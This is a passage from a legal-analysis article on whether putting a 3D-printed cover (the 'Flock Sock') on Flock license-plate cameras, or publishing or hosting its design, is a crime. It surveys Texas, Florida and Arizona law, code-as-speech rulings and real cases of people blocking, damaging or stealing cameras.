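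A defendant could challenge these totals. Flock Safety's fees include labor, so a city that adds Flock's installation work to its replacement price may be counting the same labor twice. For a destroyed camera, Texas uses the market value, or the replacement cost if the market value can't be established. A used camera might be worth less than a new one, and since $800 is only $50 above the Class A threshold, a modest discount for age would reduce the charge to Class B.

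Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Flock Camera Is Damaged?* (2026) describes an optional annual plan for agencies that replaces cameras included in the plan at no additional cost. A city with the plan may never receive an $800 bill. That probably wouldn't lower the grade of the offense in Texas, which depends on the value of the property or the cost of repair, not on who paid. It could matter more for restitution, the money a court orders an offender to pay the victim, because the city would have a weak claim to recover a cost that Flock paid.

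Florida courts may order anyone who commits criminal mischief to pay restitution for the damage, on top of a fine or jail. Under the computer law, the owner can also sue a person convicted of the offense, and the court may award attorney fees to whichever side wins. If the cover came off without damaging the camera, there might be little to pay beyond the cost of sending someone to remove it.

### "I didn't mean to break it"

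A person who chose a removable cover to avoid damage has a real argument about intent, but how much it helps depends on the state. Florida requires willful and malicious conduct, so someone who tried to leave the camera unharmed can argue that they acted without malice, even if the cover damaged it.

In Texas, the main damage offense requires intentional or knowing damage. Reckless damage is a separate crime and always a Class C misdemeanor, even if the camera is a total loss. In the melted-cover case, the defense would therefore argue that the damage was only reckless. The prosecutor would answer that the person intentionally tampered with the camera and that the tampering caused an $800 loss, which would again make the offense a Class A misdemeanor. The wording of the tampering clause seems to favor the prosecutor, because "intentionally or knowingly" is next to "tampers", not the loss.

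Arizona is the harshest of the three on this point because recklessness is enough for criminal damage of any amount, even at the felony level. A prosecutor could use SquidInk's warning about softening plastic to show that a person who had read it knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

Joking that the cover protects the camera from sunburn is unlikely to help in any state, because nobody could seriously argue that a cover over the lens was there to do that. Reaves points out that investigators can use a person's public comments, messages and photographs as evidence of intent, and that a joke may be interpreted differently alongside location records.

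Trying to cover a camera may also be a crime, even if the attempt fails. Texas punishes attempts that go beyond mere preparation, so police might be able to arrest someone they found lifting a cover toward a camera.

### Whose camera, and whose land?

SquidInk jokes that the public paid for these cameras, but courts are unlikely to accept that as an excuse. Under Texas law, having an interest in the property is no defense if someone else also has an interest that the accused had no right to infringe. A homeowner who covered a neighborhood association's camera would therefore have no defense in the fact that association dues paid for it. Arizona law also treats jointly owned property as the property of another.

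Who owns the camera affects the charge in other ways. It determines whose consent was missing and who can claim restitution, and in Texas some computer offenses carry heavier penalties if the computer belongs to the government. But not knowing who owns the camera would hardly help the accused, since none of the possible owners had agreed to the cover.

Trespass is a separate offense, and it can apply because many cameras that overlook public roads stand on private land. In Texas, a person who enters without consent after notice that entry is forbidden, such as a fence or a sign, can be guilty of trespass even if the cover never reaches the lens. Standing on a public sidewalk would normally avoid a trespass charge but would not affect a tampering charge.

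### Does it matter if the surveillance is unconstitutional?

Many people who want to cover a Flock camera believe the camera itself is illegal, and they may turn out to be partly right. Moritz writes that courts have generally upheld license plate readers, but that it is less clear whether the Constitution allows police to use the data to track people's movements over long periods without a warrant.

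Defense lawyers have asked a federal appeals court to throw out an armed robbery conviction because police searched Flock data without a warrant, according to Runnels (2026), in *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search*. They argue that the cameras give police more power than the Constitution allows.

Even a clear victory for the defendant wouldn't make it legal to cover a camera. When police gather evidence unlawfully, courts usually exclude it or overturn a conviction that depended on it. People who haven't been accused of anything can sue to stop the surveillance, as the Institute for Justice is doing in Norfolk and San Jose. In each case a judge decides whether the surveillance is lawful and what to do about it, whereas someone who covers a camera makes those decisions alone.

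A necessity defense would probably fail. It can excuse someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater, immediate harm, for example by breaking into a cabin to escape a blizzard. A camera that has photographed the same road for two years is hard to present as an emergency, and residents can still go to court or ask the city council to end the contract.

A person who holds up a protest sign has a somewhat better free speech argument than someone who covers a camera, because the sign carries a message and doesn't touch the equipment. Covering a camera can also be a form of protest, but a law against tampering applies whether the person is protesting or preparing for a burglary, and courts generally allow the state to enforce such a law against protesters.

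## Can someone be punished for publishing or hosting the design?

Based on what is publicly known, SquidInk and MakerWorld probably can't be punished for publishing or hosting the design. No known US law bans a file for printing a camera cover, so prosecutors would have to connect SquidInk to a crime that somebody else committed or planned, and prove that SquidInk intended that crime. A joke posted for anyone to download is weak proof of intent. MakerWorld faces even less risk from state prosecutors, because federal law shields websites from most liability for what their users upload. The site can still remove the design under its own rules. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that MakerWorld, Bambu Lab, the police or Flock has acted against the listing.

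### From the file to the camera

Jalopnik, while noting that its staff are not lawyers, doubts that creating the printer file is a crime. That is almost certainly right, but SquidInk also published the file, and other people may have printed it.

| Act | What a prosecutor would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the file | A plan to commit a crime with it | No offense |
| Publishing the file | Intent that somebody commit a crime, and usually more | Probably no offense |
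| Hosting the file | A federal crime, since federal law blocks most state charges | Probably no offense |
| Printing a cover | Intent to use it illegally | Lawful as a novelty, riskier with a camera in mind |
| Covering a camera | Damage or tampering, depending on the state | A crime in some states |

Section 16.01 of the Texas Penal Code makes it an offense to possess a "criminal instrument", meaning something specially designed for committing an offense, with intent to use it that way. If covering a particular camera would be an offense, someone who prints a Flock Sock after telling a friend it is for that camera might therefore be guilty even before using it. A person who prints one as a desk ornament has no such intent.

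The same section applies to anyone who makes a criminal instrument to help someone else commit an offense. That could include an activist who prints covers and hands them out for use. Applying it to SquidInk would be harder because a court would have to accept that a digital file is a criminal instrument.

### Why instructions are harder to judge than a speech

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that the First Amendment lets the government punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause "imminent lawless action" and the words are likely to cause it. A man who tells an angry crowd to smash the camera above them might meet both conditions. SquidInk's listing doesn't specify a camera or a time, and anyone it persuades still has to print the cover.

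Reaves, the Texas defense lawyer, writes that arguing for the cameras' removal "through lawful governmental action" is protected speech. *Brandenburg* also protects saying that people should break the law, as long as the words don't amount to incitement.

Instructions don't fit this test well. A speech is dangerous because it may persuade people, and the danger often passes once the crowd goes home. Instructions may persuade nobody but still help someone who decides a year later to commit a crime. Asking whether the crime was imminent therefore misses most of the harm. But many instructions have lawful and unlawful uses, and a publisher can't know what every reader will do with them.

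Courts have sometimes treated instructions as help with a crime instead of advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals.

A prosecutor could cite the *Hit Man* case against SquidInk, but the facts are very different. SquidInk has not conceded that it intended to assist criminals, as the publisher of *Hit Man* did, and there is no confirmed use of a Flock Sock that the file could have assisted.

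### Aiding, solicitation and conspiracy in Texas

Texas holds a person responsible for someone else's offense if the person encourages or aids it with intent to promote or assist it. This rule can't apply until someone illegally puts a Flock Sock on a camera. Even then, the prosecutor would have to show that SquidInk wanted that to happen. Knowing that a few strangers will misuse a product is not enough, so a hardware store isn't responsible for graffiti just because it sells spray paint. It would be easier for a jury to infer intent from selling a Flock Sock, though, because it has fewer innocent uses than spray paint.

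Criminal solicitation means asking or trying to persuade someone to commit a crime, and it can be an offense even if that person refuses. In Texas it applies only to capital and first-degree felonies. Reaves notes that criminal mischief becomes a first-degree felony at a loss of $300,000, which would mean destroying 375 cameras at $800 each. Urging people to cover a camera is therefore not criminal solicitation in Texas, although it could count as encouragement if someone then covered one.

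According to Reaves, conspiracy under section 15.02 requires a person to intend that a felony be committed and to agree with at least one other person to commit it. One of them must also do something to carry out the plan.

The last requirement is easy to meet, since buying materials could be enough, but the other two are serious obstacles. Putting a removable cover on one camera is probably a misdemeanor in Texas, unless a court accepts the disputed computer-crime theory. A stranger who downloads a file hasn't agreed with SquidInk to do anything. Reaves says in his FAQ that agreeing to interfere with a camera and taking "a real step" toward it can be enough, but he leaves out the felony requirement he gives earlier on the same page.

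The law would treat a private group differently. If four people agree to cut down a row of camera poles and one of them buys a saw, they may all be guilty of conspiracy before anyone touches a pole. A designer who joined that group could be prosecuted for the agreement, even if the design was useless to the others.

Texas law is also fairly narrow. In Florida, solicitation and conspiracy can both apply to misdemeanors, so a prosecutor there wouldn't need to show that covering a camera is a felony. A conspiracy charge would still require proof of an agreement, and a solicitation charge would require proof that the person tried to get someone else to commit an offense.

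### Does the sunburn joke help?

The joke helps SquidInk mainly by making the listing look like political satire, which the First Amendment strongly protects. A prosecutor would answer that the pretense shows SquidInk knew what the cover was really for. The remark about avoiding "troublesome labels" also suggests SquidInk had thought about criminal charges.

That remark can also support the defense. SquidInk seems to have believed a removable cover would keep people out of serious trouble, which suggests it didn't intend for them to commit a crime. But being wrong about the law is rarely a defense. If SquidInk wanted strangers to cover working cameras, and doing so is a crime in their state, a sincere belief that it was legal might not help.

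The directions for putting the cover on a camera are probably worse for SquidInk than any of the jokes, because they describe the act a prosecutor would call criminal. But they aren't addressed to anyone in particular, and a private message advising one person about one camera would be much stronger evidence of intent.

### Is a printable file speech at all?

A government could try to avoid these questions by arguing that a printable file is a working part of a machine, not speech. Courts have considered that argument most closely in a dispute over guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing firearms. New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law journal article. That November, state lawmakers made it a crime to give unlicensed people in New Jersey digital files that can program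 a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part.

Defense Distributed sued and lost in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the First Amendment can cover computer code but doesn't cover "purely functional code" that has no expressive purpose, use or intent. Judges must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys, if anything. Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free speech right to do it.

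Older rulings were friendlier to programmers. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court protected all source code, the form of a program that people can read, and compared it to a musical score. Krause rejected the comparison because a score has no purely functional use. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs could be speech between programmers but still upheld a ban on posting it because of what it made a computer do. So even if SquidInk persuaded a court that the file is speech, a government might still be able to restrict it.

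The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech. Krause explained that Defense Distributed hadn't said enough about what its files contained or how people used them, and had turned down a chance to add those facts. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026), from the gun-control side, makes the ruling sound more final than it was. The losing side's account, Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), attributes the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities" and perceived gaps in the facts. That is closer to accurate about the speech claim, but it plays down the new test, which makes such claims harder to bring.

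The law could soon change. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expression. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond. A single justice can request a response (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*), so the request doesn't mean that the Court will take the case. New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on November 25, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (Supreme Court, 2026). As of early December, the justices had not announced a decision.

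SquidInk's file is part of an obvious joke about surveillance, which would give SquidInk one advantage over Defense Distributed under Krause's test. But the joke is in the listing's text, and a printer would make the same cover without it. A court could protect the text and still treat the file as functional.

SquidInk may never need to win that argument, because no known law bans sharing files for camera covers. New Jersey had passed a law against sharing gun files, which would be an obvious model for a state that wanted to ban sharing the cover files too. Krause found New Jersey's law clear enough to enforce because it applies only to certain kinds of files that can perform a particular function.

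### Could MakerWorld be liable?

MakerWorld's main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of material supplied by someone else, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Courts have applied it to state criminal laws as well as lawsuits, so a Texas prosecutor would find it very hard to charge MakerWorld over SquidInk's file. The law also protects users who pass on other people's material, which could help the forum members who reposted the listing, but it doesn't protect SquidInk, who wrote the listing.

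Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges. But covering a city's camera is normally a matter for state law, so federal prosecutors would have to find a federal crime that fits. They would also have to show that the company meant to help people commit it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a civil case from 2023, the Supreme Court held that hosting and recommending the Islamic State's posts was not enough to make Twitter liable for aiding a terrorist attack.

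A website can also lose its immunity for material it helped to create. There is no sign that anyone at Bambu Lab worked on the Flock Sock. If the $20.99 in Jalopnik's article is the price of a Bambu accessory, the company may earn a little from people who print the cover, but Section 230 has no exception for websites that make money from what their users post.

The immunity also doesn't cover intellectual property claims. Flock could object to the use of its name, for example, though SquidInk could respond that the name is a parody. Bambu Lab has already faced an intellectual property claim, when the toy company Pop Mart sued it in China over users' copies of Labubu dolls. Tom's Hardware's *Labubu sues 3D printer maker Bambu Lab* called it the first lawsuit against a 3D-printing platform. Bambu settled, apologized and said it had removed the files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bambu Lab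 settles with Pop Mart over Labubu IP theft*.

### What MakerWorld's rules allow

MakerWorld doesn't need a court order to remove a design. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and Section 230 protects websites that remove material in good faith. An undated copy of MakerWorld's *Community Guidelines* prohibits firearms and "harmful or dangerous content". A later version, which took effect in January 2025, also bans "illegal models or objects", according to Diffchecker's *Makerworld Community Guidelines Changes*, a user's comparison of two versions of the rules.

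The ban on illegal objects doesn't apply well, because owning a Flock Sock is generally legal even where using one is not. MakerWorld could instead apply its rule on "harmful or dangerous content", which is vague enough to cover the design. Two other rules in the 2025 version could apply. One requires designers to disclose risks of injury or property damage. Jalopnik reports a warning about softening plastic, but that doesn't address the risk of a cover falling on someone. The other forbids designers from exaggerating what a model can do, which SquidInk's promise of "absolutely no damage" arguably does.

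MakerWorld reserves the right to judge violations for itself. According to the version of its rules on Diffchecker, it can take down a model, cancel the designer's earnings or close the account, and users can appeal a suspension or termination by email.

The site enforces its rules unevenly. Fabbaloo's *MakerWorld Removes Over 1,000 Models in Crackdown on Inappropriate Content* (2026) reported that the site removed more than 1,000 models in a July 2026 campaign against sexual content and admitted that its detection systems were missing too many such items. When Bambu Lab removed the Labubu copies, its automated system also mistakenly took down dozens of unrelated files, including one user's locksmithing tools.

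An arrest or lawsuit over the design would probably have made the news, so the lack of any reports suggests that neither has happened. But Flock could have sent MakerWorld a letter, or police could have requested SquidInk's account details, without anyone reporting it.

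## What has happened to people who blocked or disabled cameras?

Charges have depended mostly on whether the person marked or damaged the camera. Police in St. Petersburg, Florida, said that a retiree who blocks Flock cameras with a sign on a pole is acting legally, and there is no sign that anyone has charged him. When police have identified people they suspect of painting, bending, stealing or cutting down cameras, those people have usually faced criminal charges, often including felonies. None of the known cases involves a Flock Sock. The closest is the case of an Orlando man accused of using a long pole to paint over the lenses of six cameras.

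### How common did interference become?

Anderson's count of at least 36 states, reported on August 21, 2026, comes from NPR's review of local news reports. FOX 4's *Map*, published a week earlier, lists incidents in only nine states. FOX 4 relied mostly on other Fox stations, with some items from police and other outlets, so its map partly shows where Fox has reporters. For example, it has no entry for Texas, though Anderson's article includes a photograph of a Houston camera lying in the grass, covered in white paint.

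Neither list gives a total number of cameras. NPR counts states, so a state with one stickered camera would count the same as Minnesota, where the thefts and acts of damage Walsh describes total about 27. Winona lost all eight of its cameras within days, while Duluth and Edina each recorded six incidents. As of early August, these Minnesota agencies had reported only one arrest, in Faribault. Most of the people responsible had not been caught, so the criminal cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

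The damaged cameras are also a small share of Flock's network, since even a thousand would be less than 1 percent of it.

People were attacking cameras well before the summer. In May 2025, an officer in Edina found a camera and its solar panel that someone had apparently beaten with something like a baseball bat. Attacks probably did increase in 2026, as Anderson says, but a count based on news reports also rises when editors take more interest in the subject.

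Such a count can also miss incidents. A St. Petersburg police spokesman says in WUSF's *Flock camera debate moves from protests to vandalism* (2026) that the department "doesn't go around every day checking the cameras". In Winona, the cameras had shown no activity for 24 hours by the time an officer on patrol noticed a fallen pole. If somebody covered a camera overnight and uncovered it in the morning, the incident might never be counted.

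*Flock cameras are getting mobbed* (Brown, 2026) mentions attacks on cameras with an electric saw in upstate New York, thrown paint in Oakland, California, and a truck in Idaho. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the accused include college students, computer engineers, and a congressional candidate in Tennessee who is charged with shooting four cameras. It quotes the candidate as saying that people are "tired of being told to sit down and be quiet".

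The following cases run roughly from the least physical interference to the most.

| Place | Act or alleged act | Charges | Claimed loss | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg, Florida | Held a sign in front of cameras | None known | None | Police called it legal in August 2026 |
| Crystal, Minnesota | Held a sign in front of a camera | None known | None | Still protesting in August 2026 |
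| Orlando area, Florida | Painted six lenses | Damaging an electronic device; criminal mischief | No figure reported | Charged, August 2026 |
| Apache Junction, Arizona | Bent a pole with a truck | Felony criminal damage | No figure reported | Awaiting a court date, August 2026 |
| Faribault, Minnesota | Stole a camera | Felony interference with emergency communications; theft | About $850 | Released, with a hearing set for October 7, 2026 |
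| Suffolk, Virginia | Damaged or destroyed 13 cameras | 13 felony property counts, plus lesser charges | At least $1,000 for each felony count | Pleaded not guilty, as of July 2026 |

### The man with the pool skimmer

Carl Gunn, 77, spent Saturdays in the summer of 2026 in a lawn chair beside St. Petersburg's Flock cameras, blocking the lens with a sign on a pool-skimmer pole. In WUSF's *'Don't be following me'*, he says he became curious after seeing a camera that somebody had cut down, read about the technology, and decided he didn't like it. In FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *St. Petersburg Flock cameras*, he says he chose to block the cameras without touching them because other people were "destroying property" and he didn't want to do that.

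In late July, a passerby filmed Gunn's encounter with police, who had arrived in two squad cars. The video's caption claimed police had arrested him. Wilkins (2026), in *Wild Footage Shows Man Blocking Flock Camera With Comically Gigantic Protest Sign*, reported that the Pinellas County court database had no case under Gunn's name. The rumor may have come from the video itself, in which the passerby shouts that he'll bail Gunn out.

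The missing court record doesn't prove that police never detained Gunn, since they could have released him without a case ever reaching court. News reports are better evidence that they didn't. Carscoops' *A 77-Year-Old Florida Retiree Found A Way To Beat Flock Cameras* (2026) says that officers spoke with Gunn during at least one protest and then let him continue. News 6's *‘DOWN WITH THE FLOCK’* reports that the department confirmed in early August that his actions were legal. Gunn had also announced on local television the time and street corner of an upcoming protest, so officers who wanted to arrest him would have known where to go.

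A summary line above Walsh's article on Police1 may have added to the confusion. It refers to arrests in Minnesota, Florida and California over cameras that people allegedly "damaged, blocked or stole". Gunn is the only person from Florida in the article, which doesn't say police arrested him. Wilkins's remark that police will "come after you for that, too" is also too strong, because the officers apparently talked to Gunn and let him carry on.

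Neither Wilkins nor Carscoops quotes what the officers told Gunn. The clearest statement of the police position is News 6's one-sentence paraphrase of what the department told the station, which includes no legal reasoning. The department's opinion fits Florida's criminal mischief law because that law requires damage, but it doesn't bind prosecutors or police in other cities.

The police position is also slight evidence against the broadest reading of Florida's computer-crime law, under which blocking a lens would count as disrupting a police camera's data. Gunn acted in public every Saturday, with a sign announcing what he was doing, and under that reading he would have been committing a felony each time.

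Gunn's way of protesting probably helped him. He told WUSF that he looks for places where he won't block the sidewalk. A person who blocked traffic or trespassed to reach a camera could face charges unrelated to blocking the lens.

Reason ran a photograph of Gunn in its November 2026 issue and said he still spent his weekends this way. But the magazine quotes his August radio interview, so its description is weak evidence that he was still protesting in the fall.

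The man in Crystal, Minnesota, got the idea from a Floridian with a pool skimmer, evidently Gunn. He blocks the camera a few times a week for 20 to 30 minutes at a time, according to Anderson. Anderson stood with him while he did it and mentions no police visit, warning or charge.

### Paint on the lens

In August 2026, the Orange County Sheriff's Office accused an Orlando man of spraying green paint over the lenses of six Flock cameras at four intersections in two counties. He allegedly used a long pole to reach lenses about 12 feet up, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando man accused of spray-painting Flock cameras across 2 counties*. Investigators say cameras at nearby businesses recorded him. He faces charges of damaging an electronic device and criminal mischief, but the station doesn't say how serious either charge is or what the cleanup cost.

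The alleged act is the most similar known case to putting on a Flock Sock. In both, someone uses a pole to block the view of a camera that stays on its mount. The main difference is that somebody must clean off the paint, which could also ruin the lens, so a prosecutor can show the court some damage.

The damage to a camera may be slight. In August, somebody painted a St. Petersburg camera gold, the third act of vandalism against the city's cameras in five months. Police said they would probably "just remove the paint". *Flock camera vandalism* (DeVine, 2026) reported the same week that damage had left a St. Petersburg camera offline. That was probably the gold one, in which case the paint had still disabled it.

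If the Orlando cameras also needed only cleaning, the loss for the criminal mischief charge could be small. The other charge probably comes from Florida's computer-crime law, which police in nearby Oviedo also used in a case involving a decoy camera. If so, it could be a felony. Either charge would be harder to prove against someone who used a Flock Sock that came off cleanly.

### Pointed at the sky

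On August 8, 2026, a man in Apache Junction, Arizona, backed his work truck into a camera pole until the pole bent and the camera pointed upward. He told a television reporter in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona man uses truck to bend flock camera in Apache Junction* that he "saw it looking at the sky" and decided that was good enough. Police arrested him that night.

He says he didn't damage the camera itself, which may be true but probably won't help him much. Somebody has since removed the camera, which no longer works, and in Arizona impairing a camera's function can be a crime even without physical damage. Pointing a camera at the sky stops it from reading license plates, just as covering it with a sock does. He also said in an interview that he understood that what he did was illegal, and a prosecutor could use that against him.

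FOX 10 Phoenix reports that the charge is a felony "because of the cost of the camera", but gives no amount. If Apache Junction's camera cost the usual $800 or so, it would not meet Arizona's $1,000 felony threshold on its own, so the authorities must also be counting something else, probably the bent pole or the labor. Someone who covered a camera without damaging the pole would avoid at least the cost of the pole.

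Some consequences came before any court date. When the report appeared, he still didn't have his work truck back and didn't know when he would. He said his business was being punished too, but that it was worth it.

### The stolen camera in Faribault

The camera in Faribault, Minnesota, went offline at 1:43 a.m. on July 27, 2026. A caller told emergency dispatch who had taken it, and later said the man had brought it into the caller's shop and bragged about the theft. According to the criminal complaint, the man had told a work acquaintance that Flock cameras tracked him coming and going, and that he might take one.

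The man told police he had found the camera in the road and didn't know what it was. He led them to his garage, where the camera was lying on the floor with black tape over the lens. Police arrested him on July 28, and he appeared in court the next day. The court released him without bail until a hearing on October 7.

Walsh reports charges of felony interference with emergency communications and gross misdemeanor theft. FOX 4 adds a third charge, fourth-degree property damage. The reports could both be right, since Walsh may have left out the least serious charge.

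The city lost about $850, which led only to a gross misdemeanor theft charge. The felony charge depends on treating the camera as part of the police's emergency communications, so it would still apply if the equipment were cheaper.

That charge fits blocking a camera less well than stealing one, and prosecutors are not known to have brought it against the protester in Crystal.

### Thirteen cameras in Virginia

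The case with the most charges is in Suffolk, Virginia, where a man has pleaded not guilty to 13 felony counts of destroying property. He also faces six counts of petty theft and six of possessing burglary tools, according to *Air Force Engineer Charged In Alleged Flock Camera Destruction Spree* (Williams, 2026). The incidents took place between April and October 2025.

The incidents allegedly began when somebody turned cameras away from the road. Later, somebody knocked down the poles, and eventually the authorities noticed cameras being thrown off bridges onto the interstates below. That could have killed a driver, and a court would probably treat it much more seriously than turning a camera away.

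Police noticed the man's pickup near one of the cameras and got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on the truck. Officers then searched his home and recovered solar panels and other parts that they believe came from the cameras.

In Virginia, destroying property is a felony if the damage is $1,000 or more. The 13 felony counts therefore imply that prosecutors put the loss at $1,000 or more each time, again above the $800 price of a new camera. The early incidents, in which cameras were turned, most resemble using a cover. If the only loss was the trip to turn a camera back, it is hard to see how it could reach $1,000.

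FOX 4 lists several other cases of destruction or theft. In Port Orange, Florida, an 18-year-old faces felony charges for allegedly cutting down several cameras. In Pocatello, Idaho, a man accused of driving his truck into two cameras outside a Lowe's store is charged with felony malicious injury to property and with failing to report a crash. The Tennessee candidate, who police say admitted shooting the four cameras, faces felony vandalism charges.

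Three men in DuPage County, Illinois, are accused of stealing and vandalizing five cameras. Each faces four felony counts, two for stealing government property worth between $500 and $10,000 and two for damaging government-supported property. An $800 camera falls within that theft range, so stealing even one city-owned camera can be a felony in Illinois.

### What seems to decide the charge

The two Florida cases are the most useful to compare because the same state laws apply to both. Gunn and the man in Orlando are both said to have used a long pole to stop cameras from reading plates. Police called Gunn's act legal, while the Orlando man's led to two charges. The most obvious difference is that the Orlando man allegedly used paint. He also allegedly went from intersection to intersection, while Gunn sat beside one camera at a time, in daylight, and gave his name to reporters. Different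 police agencies handled the two cases.

A Flock Sock falls somewhere between Gunn's sign and the paint. Like the sign, it could leave the camera clean, but it stays on after the person leaves, so police could reasonably see it as closer to the paint.

Stopping a camera from working doesn't seem to be enough on its own to bring legal consequences, at least in St. Petersburg. Gunn planned one of his protests there to last three hours, during which the camera would have recorded little except the back of his sign. In Apache Junction, under Arizona's broader law, it may matter much more that a camera stopped working.

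The cost of the damage usually affects how serious the charge is. Repairing or replacing a camera and its pole can easily cost more than $1,000, the felony threshold in Arizona and Virginia, while taking off a cover should cost much less.

Langley told NPR that people who attack the cameras don't realize "they're also committing a felony". Those who destroy them often do face felony charges. Of the eight cases on FOX 4's list in which police had arrested or charged someone, seven involve at least one felony charge. For the eighth, in Monterey County, California, FOX 4 reports only an arrest.

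But the list probably makes felonies look more common than they are, because reporters are more likely to cover a man who shoots four cameras than someone who gets a ticket for putting a sticker on one. The cases also come from states with different laws, and most were still at the charging stage when reporters wrote about them in July and August 2026. Some charges may since have been reduced or dropped, and others may have led to convictions.

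## How have police and Flock responded?

As of early December 2026, no public comment on the Flock Sock from Flock or any police department has surfaced, though both have commented on other interference with cameras. Flock accepts protest but condemns damage, and warns that disabling a camera could make police miss a lead or an urgent alert. In its statements, it doesn't name a case in which that happened. Police in St. Petersburg, Florida, planned to clean the paint off a camera and carry on, while police in Oviedo, near Orlando, put up 3D-printed decoys, watched them overnight and arrested a man on three felony charges. A prosecutor later reduced the charges to two misdemeanors.

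### Silence about the Flock Sock

TechRadar's *‘I’m sorry the system has failed you’* covered the Flock Sock alongside Langley's interview with Bloomberg, but there is no sign Langley was talking about the cover. Frank wrote that it was unclear what authorities might do to someone caught putting a Flock Sock on a camera.

The silence from police and Flock isn't surprising, since police have had no confirmed use to respond to and a statement from Flock would have given the design more publicity. But it's unclear whether officers would treat a removable cover as vandalism or like Gunn's sign, which St. Petersburg police called legal.

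Police agencies were already watching for new methods. 404 Media reported that fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies share information, sent bulletins telling officers to "increase patrols" around plate readers. A center in northern Florida listed seven incidents in the state and predicted more. One in Colorado singled out an Instagram user who posted daily videos of himself taking cameras down.

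Asking officers to check on cameras after a run of thefts is ordinary police work. It is less clear why the northern Florida center also counted 11 cities that had signed up for DeFlock's week of public meetings, marches and similar events.

According to TechSpot's *Man who faced three felonies for destroying a fake Flock camera* (2026), some police have asked Axon, a rival supplier, to redesign its cameras so that people stop mistaking them for Flock's and targeting them.

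### The decoys in Oviedo

Oviedo had only eight Flock cameras, installed in February 2026 at the city's entrances and exits. The council had agreed to lease them for five years for $128,000, WFTV reported. Between July 23 and August 3, someone stole "several" of them from the Lockwood Boulevard area, police wrote in an arrest report. Vince, in *Fla. Police Use Fake Flock Cameras; Suspect Caught Damaging Decoy*, reports that two were stolen or vandalized.

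An officer then made non-recording replicas of Flock cameras at home on a personal 3D printer and donated them to the department. Police Chief Dale Coleman approved the plan, and officers watched the decoys at night.

It isn't clear when the operation began. Coleman told the mayor that officers had installed several decoys on Sunday, August 16, and watched them every night until Thursday, according to 404 Media. But WDBO's *Man arrested in Oviedo for smashing fake police Flock camera* says the decoys went up at about 10 p.m. on Wednesday, August 19. The dates matter because the city council agreed on Monday, August 17, to consider ending its use of Flock. The decoys were already up by then in Coleman's account, but in WDBO's, police installed them two days after learning that the council might get rid of the real cameras. Both accounts could be right if officers put up decoys more than once.

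At 12:57 a.m. on August 20, a sergeant allegedly saw a man in black clothing, gloves and a face mask cut a decoy from its mount with pruning shears and smash it. The man ran, but stopped when the sergeant turned on his emergency lights. ClickOrlando's *Oviedo Arrest Over Decoy Flock Camera Raises Questions About Surveillance* reports that he is 24 and lives nearby. He allegedly told officers that the cameras made him feel watched by a "constant eye" and that he had chosen the one closest to his house.

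Police arrested him on three felony charges, with a total bond of $7,500. They had asked him what a Flock camera would cost to replace, and he guessed between $1,000 and $5,000. In the arrest report, they treated his guess as proof that he thought he was destroying expensive equipment. They valued a real camera at $800 plus installation in the same report.

### The mayor's two issues

Mayor Megan Sladek said she had known nothing about the operation and was "speechless". In a Facebook post, she separated two issues that she thought people were confusing. She wrote that vandalism is wrong, whether the target is a Flock camera or a piece of art, and that police had done their job by catching someone. Separately, she wanted to know when officers had made and installed the decoys, given that the council was publicly discussing whether to drop Flock.

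Sladek, who is also an attorney, told 404 Media that someone who knew the camera was fake would still have been vandalizing a work of art. She defended the arrest even though she had opposed installing the real cameras.

In a later interview, she seemed less troubled by the secrecy. WDBO's *Mayor of Oviedo says controversial Flock cameras will be down* quotes her as saying that the council "shouldn't know about police operations". She also said this was not entrapment, because the man had come up with the plan himself. She is probably right, since entrapment generally means that police persuaded someone to commit a crime, and a decoy on a pole only offers an opportunity.

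### Did the operation work?

Coleman compared the operation to investigating someone who sells drugs on a corner. In FOX 35 Orlando's *Oviedo police use fake Flock camera to catch vandalism suspect*, he said the decoy cost almost nothing and saved the city money, and police said they could put up more.

The plastic may have cost almost nothing, but the operation also took up officers' time. Whether the arrest solved the thefts that led to the operation is unclear. Sladek pointed out that nobody knew whether the same man had taken the earlier camera at that spot, and all three charges were about the decoy. 404 Media compares the operation to earlier stings in which police left empty Amazon boxes on porches. Those stings led to no known arrests, but this one did lead to an arrest.

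The department has refused to release records that might settle some of these questions. It first told 404 Media that it had no records about the decoy from before the arrest, not even an email or text message. It then said any records were exempt from disclosure because of the criminal investigation. Both answers could be true if every record dates from after the arrest. But several nights of surveillance would normally produce at least a duty schedule, and the public can't easily check a plan that the chief approved without anything in writing.

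Police in Columbia, Missouri, also withheld details. They released at least seven reports of vandalism to Flock cameras but redacted every location, according to *Record request yields seven Flock camera vandalism reports in Columbia* (Patton, 2026). Residents could at least see from those reports how often the vandalism had happened.

### From three felonies to two misdemeanors

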